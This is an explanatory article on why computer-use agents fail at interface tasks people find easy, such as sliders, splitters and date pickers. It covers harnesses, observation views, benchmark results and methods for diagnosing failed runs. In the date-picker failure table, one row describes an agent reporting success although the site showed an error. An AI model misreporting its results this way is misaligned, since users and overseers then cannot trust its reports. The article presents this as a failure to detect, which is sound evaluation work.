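# Inverted Difficulty: Why Computer-Use Agents Fail at Tasks People Find Trivial

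## What computer-use agents are and what inverted difficulty means

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out typed instructions by operating websites and programs through the same pages and menus that people use, usually by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Researchers mostly test these agents on ordinary tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a popular test called OSWorld and found tasks such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a plain data file. A person could finish most of them in a few minutes.

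Inverted difficulty is the pattern in which an agent fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at tasks people find hard. For example, an agent may complete a long form and then fail to drag a slider to the right value.

### How an agent works

The model operates the computer only through a harness, the software that shows it the screen, carries out its actions and limits its steps. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of possible actions. The model outputs an action, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates. The harness performs the click and returns the outcome, typically with a new screenshot, and the model uses that to choose its next action. The cycle ends when the model outputs plain text instead of an action, or when the harness reaches its step limit. These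 limits can be low. Anthropic's sample loop stops after 10 rounds, and the one in OpenAI's developer guide stops after 20.

Suppose an agent has to set the arrival date on a hotel's booking form to 14 March, and it is now early December. The first screenshot shows an empty field labelled "Check-in". The agent clicks on it, and the second screenshot shows a calendar open at December. The agent clicks the "next month" arrow three times, checks in a new screenshot that the calendar shows March, and clicks on the 14. On many forms it must then click Apply or Done. That last action is the commit, the action that makes a choice take effect. Until then, the form doesn't hold the new date, even if the calendar shows it as selected.

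A person watches the screen throughout, whereas the agent works from still pictures, and not always one per action. Claude can send several actions in one reply, which the harness runs in order, stopping at the first failure. All three clicks on the arrow may therefore go out before the model has any picture of how the calendar responded. Dragging works in a similar way. In the usual form of the action the model names a start point and an end point, and the harness presses, moves and releases. (Anthropic also offers press and release as separate actions, so a model can take a screenshot in mid-drag if it chooses to.)

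*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent receives an observation that reveals part of the page's state, and must act on that observation. The partial view matters a good deal in practice because different harnesses reveal different parts of the state.

### One date field, four views

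The observation space is what the harness shows the agent of a page, and the action space is the form in which the agent may act on it. The two usually come as a pair, and the check-in field looks quite different from one pair to the next.

| View | What the agent receives for the field | How it opens the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot alone | A white box under the word "Check-in", somewhere in a picture of 1280 by 720 pixels | Click at x = 412, y = 305 |
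| Screenshot with numbered marks | The same picture, with a frame around the box and the number 14 beside it | Click mark 14 |
| Accessibility tree | A line of text: `textbox "Check-in" [ref_7]` | Click `ref_7` |
| Page code | `<div class="dp"><input id="ci">` among hundreds of other lines | Click the element with that identifier, or run a script on it |

In pixel control, the model works from the screenshot alone and acts by coordinates. It has to do all the grounding itself, which means matching "the check-in field" to the right place on the screen, and a click that lands too low may open the field underneath. With numbered marks, the model doesn't have to give coordinates. It still has to read the screenshot, now with frames and numbers drawn over it, but it only has to name a number, and the harness looks up the position.

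The accessibility tree is a text list of a page's elements with their roles and names, which browsers produce for screen readers. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), a planning method for web agents, combines the tree with numbered marks; the tree leaves out the decorative tags and scripts that clutter raw page code. Unlike a pair of coordinates, a reference such as `ref_7` still works after the page's layout shifts. But Anthropic's *Browser use tool* warns that some content has no useful entry in the tree, including interfaces drawn as a single image, remote desktops, and very long lists that load piece by piece. The agent has to use coordinates for such content.

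Using the page's structure can let an agent fill in a date field without opening the calendar. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, includes an action that sets the value of a form element directly. This works when the date field is a real form element, but if a site has built its calendar out of its own buttons, there may be no such element to set.

Developers often mix these views. BrowserGym, the harness of Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, supplies the page code, tree and screenshot together and lets the agent's developer choose which to use. It also returns an error message when an action fails, such as when a drop-down list covers the search button an agent tries to click. OpenAI now recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that operate the mouse or the browser, so that one step can contain a loop or a condition.

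In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,910 short tasks, each centred on a single control (an interactive part of an interface, such as a date picker, slider or menu). With the same pages and harness, GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks when it had the accessibility tree alongside the screenshot, and 48.9% under pixel control. It is therefore incomplete to say that GPT-5 mini can or can't use date pickers without saying which view it had.

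### The definition and its two forms

Difficulty is inverted for two tasks, A and B, when a group of people succeeds more often on A than on B, but an agent succeeds more often on B than on A. If h is the human success rate and a is the agent's, this means h(A) > h(B) and a(A) < a(B).

Difficulty is inverted when an agent does better at task B, which people find harder, than at task A, which they find easier. The agent need not be good at B. Failing the slider task is therefore not enough to establish an inversion. An agent that also fails everything people find harder is weak, but its failures don't reverse the human order of difficulty.

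Human success rates can't show which tasks people find harder when people succeed at all of them, as they did in ComponentBench, where a human operator completed every task before it entered the test. Difficulty for humans then has to be estimated another way, usually from the number of steps or the time taken. These are loose substitutes, because ten clicks in a calendar are more tedious than one drag, but few people would call them difficult.

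Inverted difficulty takes two forms, and the evidence for them differs. One form appears across fields, where AI can produce a research proof but often fails to drag an on-screen control. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Generations of mathematicians tried the problem, and most believed he was right. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. That August, Guan and colleagues published their results for window splitters, the thin bars that a user drags to resize two panes of a window. The human operator needed 1.3 steps on average, while agents passed 38.3% of the tasks.

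This contrast involves two different systems. Guan and colleagues did not test OpenAI's internal model, and nobody has reported how it handles a splitter. Its one proof also doesn't establish a success rate. GPT-5.4 allows a closer comparison because it has been tested on both mathematics and interface tasks. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that it solved an open problem in combinatorics in two of four attempts. The mathematician who contributed the problem had wondered about the same approach but found it hard to work out. On ComponentBench's drag-and-drop family, which includes moving cards on a board and widening table columns, Guan and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's success rate at 70% with the accessibility tree and 63% under pixel control.

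By the strict definition that pair is not an inversion, since two in four is the lower rate, and four attempts are too few to settle the order anyway. The result is still strange, because the two tasks are fairly close in difficulty for GPT-5.4, even though nearly all people can do one and almost none can do the other.

The other form of inverted difficulty appears within one interface, where the same agents attempt both tasks under the same conditions. Agents passed 48.9% of the tasks for choosing a range of dates and times, which took the human operator 10.5 steps on average, but only 38.3% of the splitter tasks, which took about one drag. The pass rate was lower still for resizable table columns, at 24.4%, though these took the human 1.7 steps. Similarly, in an earlier run on the project's website, ComponentBench's *Model Comparison*, agents averaged 71% at choosing an item through nested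 menus and 23% at setting a range.

These figures average over several models and views, which hides large differences. With the accessibility tree, agents passed 72.1% of drag-and-drop tasks and 76.2% of date-and-time tasks, a gap of four points. With Browser-Use, a framework that gives the agent page code and extra tools besides the screenshot, the pass rates were 29.7% and 83.4%. An inversion therefore depends on the model, its view and its harness, and changing the harness can create an inversion or nearly remove it.

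The inversion within interfaces is also one-sided. Guan and colleagues found nine types of control that people finished in two steps or fewer but that agents passed less than 60% of the time. They found no type that was hard for people and easy for agents.

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) provide independent support. They built 65 realistic websites and graded each skill within a task separately. Dragging was the weakest family of skills for all ten agents, averaging 12.4% against 38.0% for the next weakest. The agents were small models with publicly available weights, and there were so few dragging instances that each agent's own score is uncertain by up to ten points. The study confirms that agents find dragging hard, but it has no matching measure of human difficulty. The claim that people find dragging easy rests on common experience, which is probably safe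 here.

### Moravec's observation

The general idea is much older than these agents. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in "perception and mobility".

Computer-use agents, too, are better at abstract reasoning than at seeing and moving. Eight of the nine control types that Guan and colleagues picked out involve moving something to the right place on the screen.

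But Moravec was writing about machines that had to move through the physical world, and a computer-use agent has no body to balance or grip to adjust. When the model names a pixel, the harness puts the pointer on exactly that pixel, more steadily than any human hand could. The only parts of "mobility" left to the agent are choosing where a movement should start and end and noticing whether it worked. People also learn to use sliders and other graphical controls after infancy, and these interfaces are only a few decades old, so evolutionary explanations of Moravec's observation do not apply to them without further argument.

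The ninth control, the plain drop-down list that browsers supply, fits his description worst, because choosing from a list takes very little motor skill. People took 1.4 steps to use it, and agents passed 53.1% of the time.

### How the pattern shifts between model generations

Moravec's "difficult or impossible" no longer applies to finding individual controls on a screen. Until October 2024, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably identify where on a screenshot to click. The programmer Simon Willison called this ability the most important addition to Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on OSWorld had risen from under 10% to almost 70% by the time Epoch AI reviewed the test.

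Progress has also been uneven across views. Under pixel control, GPT-5 mini passed 48.9% of ComponentBench's tasks, and the later GPT-5.4 mini passed 77.1%. With the accessibility tree, the newer model did slightly worse than the older one, at 79.1% against 83.1%, so a developer who tested only with the tree would have missed the improvement.

Agents' performance on tasks people find hard also changes from one generation to the next, so a new model can create an inversion as well as remove one. GPT-5.2 failed all four attempts at the combinatorics problem that GPT-5.4 solved twice. If an agent fails both the slider and the proof, there is no inversion, but one appears if its successor can do the proof and still fails the slider.

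ComponentBench's pass rates describe an earlier generation of models. By December 2026, OpenAI's developer guide used GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples and Anthropic's used Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which Guan and colleagues tested. But Anthropic still cautions developers that drop-downs and scrollbars may be tricky for Claude to work with the mouse, and suggests keyboard shortcuts instead.

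## Measuring whether a task is harder for an agent than for a person

To show that a task is harder for an agent than for a person, researchers have to give both the same task and judge both by the same rule. The usual procedure starts with short tasks, each built around a single interface control. Researchers record people doing the tasks and write a program that checks whether the result has taken effect. They then run each agent with a step limit, preferably more than once, and compare its pass rate, steps and time with the human recordings. ComponentBench (Guan et al., August 2026) follows this procedure closely.

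### Choosing the tasks

Failures are easier to diagnose on short tasks. When an agent fails a fifty-step job, the cause may be a bad plan, a forgotten detail or one misplaced click, but a failure to set a price slider to $20–$80 has far fewer possible causes. A test can also be too short. Grounding tests only check whether a model can point to the right place, so they leave out opening the menu, correcting a mistake and pressing Apply.

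Guan and colleagues listed 97 types of control, using a standard guide to accessible web design and the catalogues of six libraries that developers use to build real sites. They sorted the types into 14 families and made 30 tasks for each type, 2,910 in all, split about evenly among easy, medium and hard. The hard tasks had to be hard in realistic ways, through cramped spacing, similar controls side by side or nested menus, and could not use tricks such as invisible buttons.

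GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks and Claude Code built the pages, so the pages may share patterns that real sites lack. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws its 438 short tasks partly from synthetic pages and partly from archived copies of real websites. On its development set, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of tasks on synthetic pages and 61.7% on real ones. On the final test set, which has only real pages, it passed 51.3%. The final set may be harder for other reasons too, but the gap within the development set suggests that results on purpose-built pages somewhat overstate an agent's ability.

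### Recording people

For ComponentBench, a human operator did every task twice while software timestamped each click, drag, keystroke and scroll. Guan and colleagues merged runs of keystrokes into single steps, removed accidental resets and kept the shorter of the two recordings. The operator needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task, and 97.8% of the tasks took ten steps or fewer.

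This is a demanding baseline, because a person doing a task for the second time already knows where everything is. Two more people later recorded a sample of 278 tasks and completed all of them. They averaged 2.90 and 3.14 steps, against 2.92 for the original operator on the same sample, so the step count depends little on the operator. But they also did each task twice and kept the shorter recording, so their results don't measure how someone would do on a first attempt.

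*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel et al., 2025) tested people who had never seen the applications. They passed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 90% of those that involved filling in forms. This kind of baseline is fairer for an agent meant to help ordinary visitors to a website, but a tester who wants to know whether an agent can replace an experienced clerk needs a baseline from people who have practised with the applications.

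### Checking that the choice took effect

One ComponentBench page shows three small tables that look alike: Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table so that it lists late payments in euros, then click "Apply filters". A program reads the page's internal state and passes the run only if all of these hold:

- The Invoices table has its payment status set to Late and its currency set to EUR.
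- The Orders and Payouts tables remain unfiltered.
- The filters took effect through the Invoices table's own Apply button.

An agent fails if it chooses both values but never commits them, or if it filters Payouts by mistake. In the first case, a screenshot would look nearly right, so a judge who relied on it could easily pass the run.

The checker must not reveal the answer to the agent. Guan and colleagues kept the target values out of the page's text and code, and removed the labels developers add for testing. A success banner appears only once the page is in the required state.

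### Setting a budget and repeating the runs

Guan and colleagues gave agents 20 steps per task, about seven times the human average. A larger budget would have done little for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved most of its tasks in the first five steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, ran out of steps on 87% of the tasks and passed only 12.6%. What counts as a step also varies between harnesses. Browser-Use allowed up to four actions in each step, so agents using it could take up to 80 actions per task.

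The main results come from a single run of each model in each view. To check how much chance affected them, Guan and colleagues ran four models twice on the 278-task sample, under pixel control and with Browser-Use. No pass rate changed by more than 1.4 points, but results on individual tasks varied much more. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks under pixel control both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Many of the tasks that changed involved drags and sliders.

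One run per task is therefore enough to estimate an average over hundreds of tasks, but finding out whether an agent can handle a particular form, such as a company's booking page, requires many runs on that form.

### Pass rates by family

The table gives pass rates for eight of the 14 families, averaged over six models. It leaves out UI-TARS, which ran in only one view. The last two columns give the views in which agents did worst and best.

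| Family | Average | Worst view | Best view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 47.7% | 29.7% (Browser-Use) | 72.1% (accessibility tree) |
| Sliders and other precise input | 59.4% | 53.8% (accessibility tree) | 74.0% (Browser-Use) |
| Text and code editors | 61.9% | 46.4% (pixel control) | 83.6% (Browser-Use) |
| Date and time | 71.2% | 59.4% (pixel control) | 83.4% (Browser-Use) |
| Expanding and scrolling sections | 72.1% | 64.1% (numbered marks) | 80.1% (Browser-Use) |
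| Checkboxes, switches and similar choices | 86.3% | 79.0% (pixel control) | 97.2% (Browser-Use) |
| Pop-ups and other overlays | 89.2% | 80.7% (pixel control) | 96.4% (Browser-Use) |
| Buttons, links and tabs | 91.6% | 83.1% (pixel control) | 97.3% (Browser-Use) |

The other six families, which include menus, tables and text fields, fall between 70% and 78% in slightly earlier figures on ComponentBench's website.

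Agents handled pop-ups almost as well as ordinary buttons, so on this evidence pop-ups don't belong with date pickers and sliders, the other usual examples of simple things that agents can't do. However, the tasks told agents to operate the pop-up, whereas on a live website a pop-up often interrupts something else. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well agents cope with an unexpected pop-up.

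Overlays were much harder in another test. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built sixty kinds of component in plain HTML and in eight libraries, and gave a mid-tier GPT-5.6 model three attempts at each version. Gao charts the results for nine kinds, which are harder than the sixty as a whole. Among these, the model passed 19 of 27 attempts at dialogs but only 9 of 27 at drawers, the panels that slide in from the edge of a page.

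The choice of library may explain part of the disagreement. The model passed every attempt at drawers built with Ant Design and Mantine, two of the three libraries that Guan and colleagues used, and failed every attempt in five of the other versions. Three attempts are too few to rank the libraries, but the results vary too much between versions to support a general claim that agents can use drawers.

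The two tests give more similar results for dates and sliders. Gao's model passed 23 of 27 attempts at date pickers and 3 of 27 at sliders. In ComponentBench, agents also did better on date and time controls than on sliders, though choosing a range of dates and times was among the hardest tasks.

Agents fail fairly often on date pickers, but these are a poor example of inverted difficulty because people find them laborious too. In UI-CUBE, date pickers took people 7.2 steps and 15.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 steps and 2.9 seconds for finding an item in a hierarchy of menus.

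### The nine inverted controls

Guan and colleagues singled out nine types of control because people needed at most two steps for them, yet agents passed less than 60% of the time.

| Control | Agents' pass rate | Human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Window splitter | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Range slider (two handles) | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Meter (a level bar to drag) | 46.5% | 1.6 |
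| Opacity slider | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| Cards on a project board | 52.1% | 1.4 |
| Plain drop-down list | 53.1% | 1.4 |
| Dragging between two lists | 56.9% | 1.7 |
| Reordering a list by dragging | 57.5% | 2 or fewer |

The comparison with 60% is more reliable at the top of this table than at the bottom. Each figure combines 720 runs (six models in four views), but the runs cover only 30 different tasks. If all the agents tended to pass or fail the same tasks, the standard error could be as high as nine points. With another set of tasks, resizable columns would still be far below 60%, but the last two entries could fall on either side of it.

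The list has changed since the earlier figures on ComponentBench's website, which include a split button and a two-dimensional colour picker instead of the meter and the plain drop-down. The colour picker took the operator 1.6 steps in those figures but 2.9 in the published paper, which put it over the limit. Columns, splitters and range sliders had the three lowest pass rates in both versions.

Counting steps also makes it easier for drags to qualify, because a drag counts as one step however precise it has to be. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found that the time people take to reach a target rises with log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. For a button 100 pixels wide and 400 pixels away, the value is 3. For a line 4 pixels wide at the same distance, it is 7.6. Grabbing a thin splitter therefore takes a person more effort than clicking a large button,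 although each counts as one step.

This weakens the case for a strict two-step limit, but splitters still seem easy for people. The operator completed every splitter task, and the average ComponentBench task took under five seconds. Timing people on each type of control would rank difficulty better than counting their steps.

### Steps and time

Agents that passed a task often took as direct a route as a person. With the accessibility tree or numbered marks, the median successful run took the same number of steps as the human recording. With the tree, Gemini 3 Flash passed 89.6% of all tasks, and 74.7% within the human step count. GPT-5.4 took more detours under pixel control, passing 83.8% of tasks but only 48.1% within the human step count. GPT-5 mini took even more detours under pixel control. Its successful runs averaged 3.6 times the human step count, and a tenth of them took at least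 nine times as many steps as the human recording.

Every agent was much slower than the operator. The fastest setup, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks, averaged 14.2 seconds on the tasks it passed, 3.7 times as long as the operator took on the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the tree was slightly slower but took only 3.6 times as long as the operator, because the operator was also slower on the tasks Gemini passed. GPT-5 mini under pixel control took 71.8 seconds, or 21.5 times as long. Since the median run with numbered marks needed no extra steps, much of the delay in the fastest setup must come from the time each step takes.

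These ratios cover only successful runs, so they leave out the time agents spent on tasks they failed. They also compare agents on different tasks, because a weaker agent tends to pass the quicker ones. The ratios depend on how busy the model's servers are, too. When Guan and colleagues repeated runs, average times changed by up to 11 seconds, while average step counts changed by no more than 0.4. Step counts are therefore the safer basis for comparing agents, although users will notice how long an agent takes.

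An agent and a person can take the same number of steps but work quite differently. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, labelled recordings of people and agents at four levels, from single clicks up to overall goals. The agents resembled people more in their methods than in their individual actions, but the agents' recordings contained fewer corrections, requests for help and recoveries from mistakes. An agent may match a person's step count partly because it skipped a correction that the person would have made.

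### Is difficulty inverted in general?

Nine of the 97 types are inverted, which is too few to establish a general rule, and most of the evidence is against one. ComponentBench pass rates fall steadily as the tasks' designed difficulty rises, from 87.3% in the easiest of four tiers to 65.2% in the hardest. The drop is steepest under pixel control, from 83.0% to 49.5%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.2 Pro assigned the difficulty ratings when it wrote the tasks, rather than deriving them from human performance. One of the ratings, the precision a task requires, is also the best predictor of agents' failures, with a correlation of 0.44, so the tiers may partly reflect what is hard for agents rather than for people.

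UI-CUBE avoids this problem because people attempted both its simple and its complex tasks. Its 136 simple tasks involve controls such as date pickers, menus and forms. Its 90 complex tasks include copying data between sources, updating the salaries of employees hired before a certain date, and working in imitations of business software such as SAP and Salesforce. Cristescu and colleagues tested five agents in late 2025.

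| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People's pass rate | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| Agents' pass rates | 66.7–84.8% | 9.5–19.4% |
| Agents' pass rates as a share of people's | 68–87% | 15–32% |

Agents and people both did worse on the complex tasks, and agents fell much further behind people on them. If difficulty were generally inverted, the gap should have narrowed or reversed. The human score on complex tasks is also probably too low, since people had to type some answers in a strict data format and failed if they made a small formatting mistake. Correcting for that would widen the gap.

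One limit of UI-CUBE is that UiPath, the automation company that produced it, also built three of the five agents. Another is that Cristescu and colleagues give agents' results only for all simple tasks combined and all complex tasks combined, so the simple-task results could hide a control as badly inverted as the splitter. UI-CUBE is good evidence against a general inversion, but it provides almost no evidence about particular controls.

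### What else can change the result

Changing the harness can affect the pass rate as much as changing the model. Srivastava and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on their final test set three times in each of two harnesses. On average, it passed 47.2% of tasks with Anthropic's computer-use setup and 64.8% with a simple screenshot-based agent they had written.

Guan and colleagues warn that their harness may understate what some models can do, because they reached the GPT models through a general chat interface rather than OpenAI's computer-use tools, and their screenshots showed no mouse pointer. This concern is reasonable, particularly for dragging, but the result for Claude Sonnet 4.0 shows that a developer's own tools don't always give the higher score.

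Screen resolution had an even larger effect in UI-CUBE. OpenAI's computer-use model passed 91.2% of the simple tasks at 1024 by 768 pixels and 35.3% on a 4K screen. The best agent, which used GPT-5 for planning, fell from 94.1% to 69.1%. The simple-task results given earlier are averages over three resolutions. At the lowest resolution, the best agent scored within four percentage points of people, so testing only on small screens would have shown hardly any gap.

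The wording of the instructions matters too. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions for an unusual dragging task, telling it to explore before trying to solve the task and explaining that the view moved with the pointer. With these additions, the model completed 11 of 50 trials instead of 1. A comparison between agents and people is only fair if both get the same hints.

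### Results for newer models

Guan and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than those in their main results, on a separate set of 912 hard tasks. It passed 65.4% under pixel control, the best result for that type of control, and took 9.5 times as long as a person on the tasks it passed.

Lu and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. In their plain dragging task, the agent must move an object into the matching outline among several slots. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 succeeded in all 150 trials. Ordinary dragging to a visible target is no longer a general weakness of leading models, and ComponentBench's 47.7% for drag and drop is probably out of date for them.

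The same models did far worse when they had to work out how the screen responded to the mouse. In a second version of the task, the object moved by a hidden multiple of the pointer's movement, and the four models succeeded in 0% to 6% of trials. When they had to rotate part of an image into line without knowing how far or in which direction each movement would turn it, GPT-6 Astra managed 65.3% and Claude Opus 5 managed 32.7%. (Both did worse still when the control was an outer ring.)

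These tasks are harder than dragging a normal slider, whose handle follows the pointer exactly. The results compare models only with one another, so they don't show that the tasks are harder for agents than for people. Lu and colleagues also didn't test table columns or splitters, where the target is much thinner than a slot.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares the newest models with people, though on long workflows rather than single controls. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, and its designers tried to make them equally demanding by comparing how many steps a person would need. People needed 67.5 steps on average. They had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks before. The agents worked from screenshots.

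| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

All three models outscored people on Linux, so the 2025 finding that agents collapse on long workflows no longer holds everywhere. On iOS, all three scored more than 30 points below people.

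The figures suggest that tasks of roughly equal difficulty for people can differ greatly in difficulty for agents. People's success rate was five points higher on macOS than on Linux, while all three models' rates were 31 to 56 points higher on Linux. With 48 tasks per platform, the human difference is too small to be sure of, so the figures meet the definition of inverted difficulty only if taken literally. Shen and colleagues score only the final state of a long workflow, so we can't tell from their pass rates which control, if any, caused a failure.

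## Finding out why an agent fails on a form control

A pass rate shows which controls an agent fails on, but not what it did wrong. To find that out, a tester has to read the record of a failed run. For each step, a full record contains the screenshot the model received, its written reasoning, the action it output, any error message, and the screenshot the harness took afterwards.

### The first wrong step

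The end of a failed run often doesn't show what caused the failure. Guan and colleagues describe a ComponentBench run in which GPT-5 mini had to drag "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. The run failed because the assigned list also contained "Admin". The agent's first drag had started one row too high and moved Admin instead. The agent later moved Editor but never put Admin back.

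*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures backwards. The tester starts from what is wrong at the end, compares the screenshots before and after each earlier step, and stops at the earliest step that introduced the mistake rather than carrying it over from a previous step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines this step as the one where a correct action, followed by correct actions to the end, would have turned the failure into a success. Taken literally, this definition also covers an early mistake that the agent noticed and undid. Working back from the wrong final state excludes such mistakes because they have no effect on that state.

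Four comparisons then help to identify the kind of mistake:

- **The earlier screenshot and the reasoning.** If the reasoning describes something the screenshot doesn't show, the model misread the screen.
- **The reasoning and the action.** If the model meant to click Apply but its coordinates fall on Cancel, it understood the task and missed the target.
- **The action and the later screenshot.** If a correct action had no effect, the fault may lie in the page or the harness. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, found a harness that placed every click at three-quarters of the intended coordinates.
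- **The later screenshot and the next piece of reasoning.** If the model reports a change that didn't happen, it misread the result.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a spreadsheet task called for a line chart, but the finished chart had points and no lines. At step 21, the agent had stated in its reasoning that "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. Comparing the agent's reasoning with the screenshot is enough to identify this as a misreading.

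People usually agree on which step of a failed run went wrong first. Two researchers separately labelled 204 failed OSWorld runs and chose the same step in 85.8% of them, though both could see an automatic tool's suggestion, which may have raised their agreement. Automatic tools did much worse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro examined 144 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it picked the right step 29.2% of the time and came within two steps 47.9% of the time.

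A run can also contain more than one serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues restarted the 144 failed runs just before the first wrong step and gave the agent the human diagnosis. The agent avoided the original mistake in 75 runs, but made a new serious one in 46 of those. A tester who has found the first wrong step should therefore read the rest of the run.

The cause of a failure is easier to find when there is a successful run of the same task to compare it with. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares successful and failed runs step by step to find where they diverge. Such pairs are often available for borderline tasks, since the same model may pass on one run and fail on the next.

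### A date picker

Suppose again that in early December an agent has to set a hotel's check-in date to 14 March. This time the calendar shows two months side by side and has an Apply button.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | The click lands on a neighbouring field | The next screenshot shows no calendar, or the wrong one |
| Notice that it opened | The agent clicks the field again, which closes the calendar | The calendar appears in one screenshot and is gone in the next |
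| Reach March | The agent goes too far, or one of its clicks on the arrow doesn't register | The month in the heading doesn't match the number of clicks |
| Choose the 14th in the right calendar | The agent picks 14 April from the right-hand month, or sets the check-out date | A 14 is highlighted under the wrong heading |
| Keep the panel open | Scrolling or clicking outside closes the panel and discards the choice | The panel disappears and the field is still empty |
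| Commit | The agent stops without clicking Apply | The last screenshot shows the right day highlighted in an open panel |
| Check the field | The site rejects the date, and the agent doesn't look | An error message appears beside the field, but the agent reports success |

Several of these mistakes leave the field empty. The calendar may never have opened, it may have closed before the agent clicked Apply, or the agent may have skipped Apply. Only the intermediate screenshots can show which of these happened.

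Those screenshots may be missing if the model sent all three clicks on the arrow in one reply, because the record may hold only one screenshot for all three. In that case, the tester can repeat the run with one action per reply, so that the harness takes a screenshot after each click.

Timing can mislead the agent too. A calendar may take half a second to appear, and a harness that takes its screenshot sooner will send the model a picture without it. The model then reasonably clicks the field again, which closes the calendar. In the record, the agent appears to have overlooked an open calendar. If the problem disappears when the harness waits longer before each screenshot, the cause was timing rather than the model's reading of the screen.

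### A slider

To set a slider, an agent has to find it, grab the handle and let go at the right place. The last step requires converting a value into a distance. On a slider that runs from $0 to $500 along a track 400 pixels long, the handle for $80 belongs 80/500 × 400 = 64 pixels from the left end. Each pixel is worth $1.25, so letting go four pixels too far makes the price $5 too high, while a click four pixels off target would still work on an ordinary button.

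A calibration error is recognisable because the value changes with each drag but settles above or below the target. In one of Guan and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42% under pixel control. It chose the correct meter from the first step and moved the bar from 15% to 28%, but its nudges kept shrinking and it ran out of steps. The bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so the agent needed to move it about 27 pixels in total.

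If the control's value never changes, the agent probably missed the handle. If the value moves steadily away from the target, the agent has the direction wrong. Guan and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, challenge their explanations of 20 failed runs. It rejected "calibration" as the explanation for one run because the agent had kept turning a number control the wrong way.

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures finding a control separately from setting it. In each of its 2,209 tasks, the model sees one screenshot and has to point to the control, then to the exact place that would produce the requested value. UGround-7B, the best of eight older models, found the control in 53.0% of tasks but the exact place in only 22.8%. The gap was especially large for sliders and the seek bars in media players, and much smaller for steppers, which people set by clicking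 plus and minus.

A further experiment suggests that most of the models' failures came from misplacing the point. On mobile screens, Gemini 2.5 Flash set 17.6% of controls correctly. Adding a written description of the target barely changed this (17.9%), but adding the coordinates of a box around the target raised it to 26.1%. Gemini had produced both hints itself in a separate step, so it could sometimes locate the target when that was its only task.

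In *DragOn*, Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026) tested four kinds of dragging in a similar way. The model sees one screenshot and gives a start point and an end point, with no second attempt. The test set has 250 tasks of each kind.

| Model | Sliders | Spreadsheet cells | Highlighting text | Resizing and rotating shapes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 37.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 27.7% |
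| GPT-5.4 | 45.6% | 28.0% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, trained on drags | 62.8% | 13.2% | 33.2% | 32.0% | 35.3% |

After training on about 3.5 million example drags, a small open model (last row) beat both leading models on everything except spreadsheet cells.

The scores for shapes are probably too low. When someone widens a shape by its side handle, only the horizontal distance matters, but Bout and colleagues accepted a drag only if it ended close to one chosen spot. They conclude that most of the remaining errors on shapes are small offsets. That fits their own trained model, which rose from 32.0% to 57.2% when they enlarged the target area. But GPT-5.4 rose only to 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 16.0%, so those two models must often have been far from the target.

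Single-attempt tests don't show whether an agent can correct a drag after seeing its result. Agents could try again in ComponentBench but still often failed on sliders. In Lu and colleagues' later tests, plain dragging had become easy for leading models, but calibration was still difficult.

### An editable table

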